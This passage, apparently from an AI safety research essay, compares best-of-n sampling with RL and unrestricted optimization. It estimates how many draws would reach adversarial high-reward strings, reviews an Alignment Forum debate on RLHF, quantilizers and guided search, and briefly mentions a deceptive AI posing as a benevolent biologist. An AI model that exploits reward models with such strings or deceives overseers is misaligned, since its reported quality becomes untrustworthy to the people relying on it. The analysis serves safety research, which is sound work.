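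Top-p does not protect against this kind of fault, because it keeps any token with a high probability, including a wrong one. The truncation step can also fail. In the same period, a compiler bug sometimes made a fast, approximate operation for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, which could remove the most likely token from consideration. In an earlier bug, two parts of the system used different numerical precision, 16 and 32 bits, and identified different tokens as the most likely.

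Anthropic gives no rate for the corrupted outputs, so this calculation assumes that a fault turns one answer in a billion into uniformly random tokens, and that 1% of random twenty-token strings are adversarial. Faults then produce an adversarial string once in 10¹¹ answers, while the tail of the model's own distribution produces one in 10⁶². The tail would be the more likely source only if the fault rate were below 10⁻⁶⁰. The same threshold applies to any single nonsense string of twenty tokens, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹ through faults and 10⁻¹⁶² through the tail.

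Such faults make nonsense more common, but not necessarily nonsense with a very high reward. On the normal curve fitted to the rewards of random tokens, a reward of +43.78 had a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰, so a fault that produces random tokens hardly makes that reward more likely.

Errors in the scores are a greater danger to best-of-n, because it always keeps the sample with the highest score. Suppose a fault makes one score in a billion far too high. A trillion draws would include about 1,000 such scores, and one of them would almost certainly be the highest. The selected answer would usually be an ordinary one, no better on average than a single random draw. At very large n, best-of-n seems more likely to fail this way than by returning gibberish.

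The postmortem also gives some evidence that one junk token need not lead to more, since Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that recovers this well is much less likely to produce a junk answer of 2,048 tokens than one in which a single bad token turns everything after it into junk.

### How many samples today's computers could draw

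Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Together, these chips could perform about 10³⁰ such operations a year.

As a rule of thumb, generating one token takes two operations per model parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a twenty-token answer takes about 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size doubles that. All the world's AI chips could then generate and score about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ such answers in a year, which is 41.9 nats. For answers of 2,048 tokens, the figure is 1.5 × 10¹⁶, or 37.3 nats. These are upper estimates, because they ignore the prompt and assume every chip runs at its maximum speed. At a tenth of that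 speed, both figures would be 2.3 nats lower.

At this rate, 10⁶² draws of twenty tokens would take about 6 × 10⁴³ years. Growth in computing would not shorten this enough to matter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the whole world's computing power quadrupled every year, the annual budget would grow by 1.4 nats a year and reach 143 nats, or 10⁶² draws, after 73 years. Power would run out long before then. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts existing chips' power demand at more than 10 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, 10⁶² draws a year would take more than 10²⁷ times the Sun's power output.

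### How many samples the universe could draw

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated a limit that no improvement in chips can overcome. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest state can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the universe, Lloyd took the energy of all matter within the distance that light has traveled since the Big Bang and multiplied the rate by the age of the universe. Leaving out small numerical factors, the result is

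ρc⁵t⁴/ħ,

where ρ is the density of matter, c is the speed of light and t is the age. This comes to about 10¹²⁰ operations, or 276 nats.

Each sample takes many operations to draw and score. Even if each chip operation used only one of the operations Lloyd counts, the universe could have drawn and scored at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁰⁸ twenty-token answers, which gives a log n of about 249 nats. Lloyd also limits the memory available in matter to about 10⁹⁰ bits, but this doesn't restrict n because best-of-n only has to store the best answer so far.

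One can also wait much longer instead of turning the whole universe into a computer. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta considered the claim that a monkey hitting keys at random will eventually type the works of Shakespeare. They assumed 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one key per second on a 30-key keyboard for 10¹⁰⁰ years, their estimate of the time left until the heat death of the universe. That is 6.4 × 10¹¹² keystrokes, or about 260 nats.

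Typing a given phrase of L characters at random takes about 30ᴸ keystrokes on average, which corresponds to 3.4 nats per character. One chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "Bananas" in its working life. The 23 characters of "I chimp, therefore I am" would almost certainly appear before the end of the universe, and the longest phrase with a good chance of appearing by then is about 76 characters. For the children's book *Curious George*, the chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁴³. Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite version of the infinite monkey theorem is misleading in a finite universe.

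In these terms, finding any one of the adversarial twenty-token strings is as hard as typing a given 42-character phrase at random, and finding one particular nonsense string is as hard as typing a given 110-character phrase. The chimpanzees would type the shorter phrase but almost certainly not the longer one. The table lists these limits and the numbers of samples needed in order of size.

| Limit on n, or cost of a target | Nats |
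|---|---|
| Limit: different answers from a 32-bit seed | 22.2 |
| Limit: 2,048-token answers from all AI chips in a year | 37.3 |
| Limit: twenty-token answers from all AI chips in a year | 41.9 |
| Cost: adversarial junk document of 2,048 tokens, favorable assumptions | 42.5 |
| Limit: different answers from a 64-bit seed | 44.4 |
| Cost: any adversarial string of twenty nonsense tokens | 143 |
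| Limit: twenty-token answers from the whole universe so far | 249 |
| Limit: keystrokes of 200,000 chimpanzees in 10¹⁰⁰ years | 260 |
| Cost: one given string of twenty nonsense tokens | 373 |
| Cost: best string found against Starling | 1,340 |
| Cost: any string of 2,048 independent junk tokens | 14,148 |

The adversarial junk document is the only target in the table that is close to feasible with today's computing power. Finding one would take all the world's AI chips about 200 years at their present number, or one year if their number first quadrupled annually for about four more years. A stricter truncation rule could make the same document impossible to sample, with almost no extra computing, just by removing the few unlikely tokens that begin every such document.

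## The dispute over whether the restriction is one of degree or of kind

Some strings are so unlikely that best-of-n would need more draws than anyone could make to return them. An unrestricted optimizer returns the highest-reward string however unlikely it is. Some people see this as a difference of degree, because with enough draws best-of-n would return the same string. Others see a difference of kind, because they think sampling and optimizing are different operations that fail in different ways.

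The question came up in December 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more dangerous than other ways of getting useful work out of a language model, such as generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. RLHF trains the language model itself to earn higher rewards. Buck didn't think RLHF was more dangerous.

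### The exchange about zero probability

A commenter called davidad argued that the restriction is one of kind. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive invention to an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to occur with the features they want, such as consistency with known facts. Training for approval can break this correlation because it changes the model, but filtering leaves the model unchanged, so an output that passes the filter is still likely to have the features the raters wanted.

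Another commenter, Erik Jenner, first objected that very strong filtering might break the correlation too. Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's ratings. After a reply from davidad, Jenner agreed that training looked worse. A model might have partly separate mechanisms for being truthful and for earning high ratings, and training could strengthen the second without the first.

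A third commenter, LawrenceC, read this as a claim that training can produce outputs with zero probability under the base model, while sampling can't, and replied that the claim is false unless top-p sampling or rounding removes tokens. Otherwise every token has a positive probability, so enough sampling would find the same outputs. LawrenceC called the point "super pedantic", since training finds sentences with a surprisal above 30 nats all the time and nobody will ever run best-of-exp(30) (about 10¹³ draws). But LawrenceC added that best-of-exp(30) is "not clearly safe either".

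Jenner answered, "No, I'm not claiming that," and said instead that 30 nats of optimization through training might lead to worse results than best-of-exp(30), because training might find a different solution with an equally high reward. LawrenceC saw no disagreement, so neither ended up defending the view that training reaches strings that ideal sampling never could.

The comparison works if the 30 nats measure how much likelier training has made a whole class of outputs. Best-of-n needs about 10¹³ draws to make any class that much likelier. High surprisal alone doesn't show that an output is hard to reach by sampling. At an illustrative 2 nats per token, one particular answer of 100 tokens has a surprisal of 200 nats even if it is ordinary, and the base model produces answers like it on every draw.

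"Never" is also too strong as a claim about what is physically possible. At the previous section's rate for an 8-billion-parameter model, all the world's AI chips could draw and score 10¹³ answers of 2,048 tokens in about six hours, work that would take one H100 about 11,000 years. The obstacle is the price, which nobody is likely to pay for one answer.

Whether best-of-exp(30) is safe depends on the kind of danger. A set of nonsense strings with total probability 10⁻⁶² would be selected at most once in 10⁴⁹ runs. Fluent exploits are much more common, and they may have lowered quality after only a few hundred draws in the experiments described earlier.

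### Two correlated scores

Jenner illustrated the argument with two positively correlated, normally distributed quantities, X for the measured reward and Y for true quality. One can draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, or change the distribution so that a single draw usually has an X that high.

Suppose X and Y each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The highest of 1,000 values of X averages 3.24. For any given X, the average of Y is half of X, so the Y paired with the highest X averages about 1.62. If the mean of X is instead shifted to 3.24 and nothing else changes, the average of Y stays at 0.

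| Method | Average X | Average Y | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 by X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Shift X only | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Cheapest change that reaches the same X | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The last row is the tilted distribution from the section on long outputs. It multiplies the probability of every pair by a factor that depends only on X, so it leaves the distribution of Y for each X unchanged. Best-of-n does the same with a different factor. Shifting X alone changes the relationship between X and Y and has a higher KL divergence.

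This supports Buck's reply to davidad. Buck pointed out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should end up at the tilted distribution, and saw no reason why this would cause more of the problems davidad raised than best-of-n does. In the example, a perfectly optimized policy preserves the correlation, because breaking it would increase the KL penalty without increasing the reward. Jenner's worry applies to training that stops at some other distribution, and Jenner acknowledged being unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes.

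The example also shows that the argument depends little on unreachable outputs. A pair with a high X and a negative Y has a positive probability under all three methods, but best-of-1,000 returns a pair with a negative Y about 3% of the time, while shifting X alone does so half the time.

Buck also cited experiments by Gao and colleagues that found a similar relationship between proxy and gold rewards for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC noted that at equal proxy reward, the trained policies had a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. Both findings can be true if training also changes features that affect neither score, such as tone. Gao's result is evidence that training doesn't break the correlation between the rewards much more than selection does, at least for that pair of reward models. But davidad's main concern was the gap between a human's quick rating and the verdict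 of a research group with unlimited time, which the experiments didn't measure.

### A case where training gets further than sampling

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, worked out an example in which training does worse than filtering. A model combines three modules. Module A makes outputs true and persuasive, B makes them only true, and C makes them only persuasive. Each module contributes a normally distributed amount, weighted by how much it counts, and the three weights add up to 1. The reward measures only persuasiveness, and training can change only the weights.

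Let each module have a standard deviation of 1 and start with a weight of one third. A and B each contribute 1 on average, and C contributes 2. The average output has a persuasiveness of 1 and a truth score of 0.67. Training moves all the weight to C because C adds the most persuasiveness. As a result, persuasiveness rises to 2 and the truth score falls to 0. Best-of-36 also reaches a persuasiveness of about 2, but it raises the truth score to 1.17.

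If C contributes 10 on average instead, training reaches a persuasiveness of 10, again with no truth. The untrained model averages 3.67, which is more than 13 standard deviations lower, so best-of-n would need roughly 10⁴¹ draws to reach 10. Those outputs had a positive probability before training, but training made them typical by changing three numbers.

Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on a limit in the trained model, which has no setting of its weights that reproduces what filtering would return. Marks also doubted that the example explains the failures people see in practice, because it predicts no decline in quality under best-of-n, and there is one.

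Rohin Shah's conclusion about extreme outputs was almost the opposite of davidad's. Shah argued that training can change how a model produces its answers, while filtering can reach a high reward only by drawing ever more extreme outputs from the same model. Filtering should therefore suffer more from failures that appear only at extremes. In the three-module example, a persuasiveness of 10 is ordinary for the trained model but would be an extraordinary coincidence for the original one.

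### One sentence with an enormous reward

Another of LawrenceC's examples is closer to the problem of gibberish. There are a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely, choosing at random among those with rewards above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. LawrenceC thought it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to set a KL penalty that raises the reward without making the model repeat the adversarial sentence endlessly.

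The tilted distribution shows why, with α again as the strength of the tilt.

| Method | Average reward of normal sentences | Share of adversarial outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 0.0001% |
| Tilt, α = 0.0001 | 50.1 | 2% |
| Tilt, α = 0.0002 | 50.2 | 99.8% |
| Best of 100 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Tilt with rewards capped at 100, α = 1 | 99 | 0.01% |

The uncapped tilt goes wrong before it noticeably improves the normal sentences. Best-of-100 improves them almost as much as possible and rarely returns the adversarial sentence, because it uses only the ranking of the rewards. LawrenceC mentioned that removing the huge errors, for instance by clipping, prevents the problem. With rewards capped at 100, the tilted distribution does about as well as best-of-100.

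A simple cap on rewards therefore gives reinforcement learning much of the protection that best-of-n gets from using only rankings. The protection from rankings has a limit, because best-of-n returns the adversarial sentence half the time at n = 693,000.

### Whether sampling is a form of maximization

The same disagreement arises more generally over how to find a plan or an essay that meets some standard. One can sample from a generative model, conditioned on the standard being met, or search all possible texts for the one that a scoring function rates highest. Some people think these methods are roughly equivalent, as long as the search is penalized for departing from the model.

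The argument for equivalence is short. Let M be the model's distribution and u(y) the score of output y. Now choose a new distribution Π to maximize

E[u] − KL(Π from M),

where the average E[u] is taken over Π. The best Π is the tilted distribution with α = 1, which is a reweighted version of the model. Exact conditioning is the extreme case in which every output that meets the standard has the same score and every other output has a score of minus infinity.

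In one counterexample, the task is to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling five essays and keeping the most positive should produce a reasonable essay. Searching all possible texts for the one with the highest positivity score, minus a penalty for improbability, might produce the word "good" 600 times.

The second result can follow even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose a typical favorable essay has a surprisal of 3 nats per token, or 1,800 nats in total, while the repetition has only 60 nats because each further "good" becomes easy to predict. Any one sensible essay then has a log-probability 1,740 nats lower than the repetition's, but favorable essays as a group may still make up 20% of what the model writes.

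The equivalence still holds because the KL penalty applies to distributions. A policy that writes favorable essays in their original proportions has a KL of ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats, while a policy that always repeats "good" has a KL of 60 nats. The repetition is the best single string, but the essays form a much better distribution. Looking for the best string instead of the best distribution ignores how many good strings there are.

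The Gumbel-max trick from the previous section can also draw exact samples of whole texts by maximizing over strings instead of tokens. Among e¹⁸⁰⁰ essays, the largest noise is around 1,800 nats, which cancels the surprisal of an individual essay. The repetition gets only one draw of noise, usually a few nats. Sampling is therefore a form of maximization if the objective includes this noise, but without the noise, the search can return a string that sampling almost never would.

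The equivalence shows that conditional sampling and KL-penalized training both choose among distributions with a penalty for leaving the base model. An unrestricted optimizer has no such penalty, so the equivalence doesn't show that best-of-n behaves like a search over all strings.

### Quantilizers make the limit explicit

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a method that deliberately limits optimization. It starts with a trusted base distribution and a fraction q, ranks the outputs by some measure of utility, and returns a random output from the top q. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 0.1-quantilizer returns an output from the best 10%, and a 0-quantilizer is a maximizer.

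A quantilizer makes each output in the top q fraction 1/q times as likely and gives every other output zero probability. If some outputs cause hidden harm, the average harm can rise by at most a factor of 1/q, whichever outputs they are. In the thread under Buck's post, LawrenceC cited Taylor's proof that quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility possible under such a guarantee, and described best-of-n as an approximation to a quantilizer.

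A quantilizer with q = 1/n and best-of-n sampling can each make an output at most n times likelier, but they spread the probability differently. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ always returns an output from the top millionth, while best-of-1,000,000 misses it 37% of the time. If the nonsense strings at the very top of the ranking have a combined probability of 10⁻⁶², both methods return one of them about once in 10⁵⁶ runs.

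If q stays at 10⁻⁶, the ceiling stays at a million however many samples one draws with more computing power, as in the variant of best-of-n described in the first section. In ordinary best-of-n, more computing power can raise the ceiling unless someone fixes n.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that drawing about 1/q samples and keeping the best is very useful, because doing so gains only log₂(1/q) bits of optimization. A million draws gain about 20 bits. A larger gain requires more draws and weakens the guarantee. The post is less concerned with nonsense than with coherent outputs from increasingly unlikely speakers, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist.

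One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't start from a generative model, and thought an unsafe base distribution was the greater danger. Another noted that the guarantee depends on hidden harms having an upper limit. Such a limit is plausible for nonsense answers that go to a person, who can discard them. If a machine carries out the output automatically, a single nonsense answer could do vastly more harm than an ordinary mistake, and a factor of 10¹³ would then be much less reassuring.

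### Finding a string can be cheap even if its probability is tiny

Sampling takes about 1/p draws to find a string of probability p. A guided search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so the number of strings it tries need not depend on p. Sampling from Llama would take about 10⁵⁸² draws to produce the best string that Kwa and colleagues found against Starling. Their search must have tried fewer than 10³⁰ strings, because no search that large could have finished.

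Guidance helps a search only if the reward reveals partial progress. Suppose producing an adversarial string takes 21 stages, and each stage succeeds once in 1,000 draws after the previous one has succeeded. Drawing whole strings takes about 10⁶³ attempts. If the search can identify each success from the reward, it can save that progress and start the next stage from there, so it needs about 21,000 attempts.

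Reinforcement learning can work this way too. It samples from the current model, makes the better outputs more likely, and samples again from the changed model, so it never has to draw the final string from the original model. But it still has to sample each improvement before rewarding it, so training may get stuck where no intermediate output earns a higher reward.

Guided search has no advantage over best-of-n sampling when the target gives no partial signal. In ARC's hash example, a wrong input gives no hint of what to change, so finding an input with a given 256-bit hash takes about 10⁷⁷ attempts by either method.

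| Target | Independent draws | Search that uses feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty junk tokens, with each token checked at once | 10⁶⁰ strings | about 20,000 tokens |
| A string reached through 21 visible stages | 10⁶³ strings | about 21,000 attempts |
| An input with a given 256-bit hash | 10⁷⁷ inputs | 10⁷⁷ inputs |
| Best string found against Starling | 10⁵⁸² strings | fewer than 10³⁰ strings |

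The first row is a variant of the token-by-token selection described earlier. With a junk mass of 0.1%, it redraws each token until it gets a junk one. A laptop could do this, and the resulting string has the same distribution as one found by drawing about 10⁶⁰ ordinary strings and keeping one made entirely of junk, which nobody could do.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models* (2025) develops a more refined method for making outputs satisfy a constraint, such as a rule about which tokens may come next. Checking every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 is slow, so the method uses adaptive rejection sampling, which typically needs far fewer checks. Enforcing a constraint token by token can also distort the distribution over whole strings, since an allowed token may leave no valid way to complete the string. To correct this distortion, the method estimates a weight for each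 partial output and uses the weights in sequential Monte Carlo.

Such methods find an improbable string with far less work than independent sampling. The string remains just as improbable under the base model, and a correct weight reflects that. A developer who says that best-of-10⁶⁰ is physically impossible is right about independent draws, but someone with a good enough guided sampler could still obtain what best-of-10⁶⁰ would have returned.

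### The case for degree

The simplest argument for a difference of degree is that every permitted string becomes likely to appear after some finite number of draws. Best-of-n is plain sampling at n = 1 and approaches maximization as n grows, but no value of n marks a switch between the two, because each extra draw slightly raises the limit on how far the method can depart from plain sampling. For long outputs with additive rewards, using exp(mδ) draws approximates the tilted distribution with the same KL limit per token.

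This argument is sound for an ideal sampler, but it covers all values of n, while any real system uses one value or a small range. The fact that best-of-n sampling reaches further as n grows doesn't mean it can reach adversarial strings at the values a real system uses.

Gao and colleagues found similar results for selection and training, which adds some support, but only over a limited range. Their largest best-of-n run had a budget of 11 nats, so it can't show whether the two methods still behave alike when the only better outputs have a surprisal of hundreds of nats and no likelier string gets a similar reward.

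### The case for kind

Truncation gives some strings a probability of exactly zero, so no number of draws can produce them. These zeros come from the truncation rule, so they don't establish a difference in kind between best-of-n and optimization, though they may look like the clearest evidence of one. An optimizer that searched only the permitted strings couldn't reach the excluded strings either, and best-of-n without truncation would have no exact zeros.

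A better argument is that best-of-n draws its samples without regard to the reward, while a guided optimizer uses the reward to choose where to look. Adding another stage to the 21-stage example therefore multiplies the number of samples best-of-n needs by 1,000, but adds only 1,000 attempts for the guided optimizer.

This difference between the procedures is one of kind, but it doesn't always change the results. Both procedures fail on the hash problem, and both succeed on a target with probability one in 100. Davidad's argument about correlations is also weaker support than it first seems, because a perfectly optimized KL-penalized policy preserves the same correlations as best-of-n.

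### A difference of kind relative to a budget

Both sides can be right, because the budget needed to reach a string depends on the string. Every permitted string can be reached with some large enough budget, which supports the view that the restriction is one of degree. But every realistic budget leaves some strings far out of reach, which gives a precise meaning to the view that the restriction is one of kind.

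On this third reading, the number of independent draws, n, is fixed in advance, and a set of strings with total probability p is out of reach if np is negligible. Cryptographers reason similarly about secret keys. Anyone could guess a random 256-bit key with enough attempts, but they don't regard it as only somewhat harder to guess than the combination to a bicycle lock.

For a single target, the line between reachable and unreachable is fairly sharp, which weakens the natural objection that it is arbitrary. The chance of drawing a string of probability p rises from 1% to 99% as n goes from 0.01/p to 4.6/p, an increase of about 6 nats. A target at 143 nats is so far beyond a budget of 37 that the exact position of the line makes no difference.

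The distinction between degree and kind matters for targets close to the budget, such as the adversarial junk document at 42.5 nats. Calling that document unreachable in kind would be misleading, since a few years of growth in computing could bring it within reach. For the adversarial strings of twenty nonsense tokens, 1,000 times as many draws would only raise the chance of finding one from about 10⁻⁴⁶ to 10⁻⁴³.

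The reading also requires an estimate of p for the whole adversarial set and a fixed procedure. An overlooked source of junk could make the estimate wrong by far more than 6 nats. The procedure matters because a budget of 10¹³ independent draws excludes the twenty nonsense tokens, but a guided search with 10¹³ evaluations may find them, even with the same base model and reward model.
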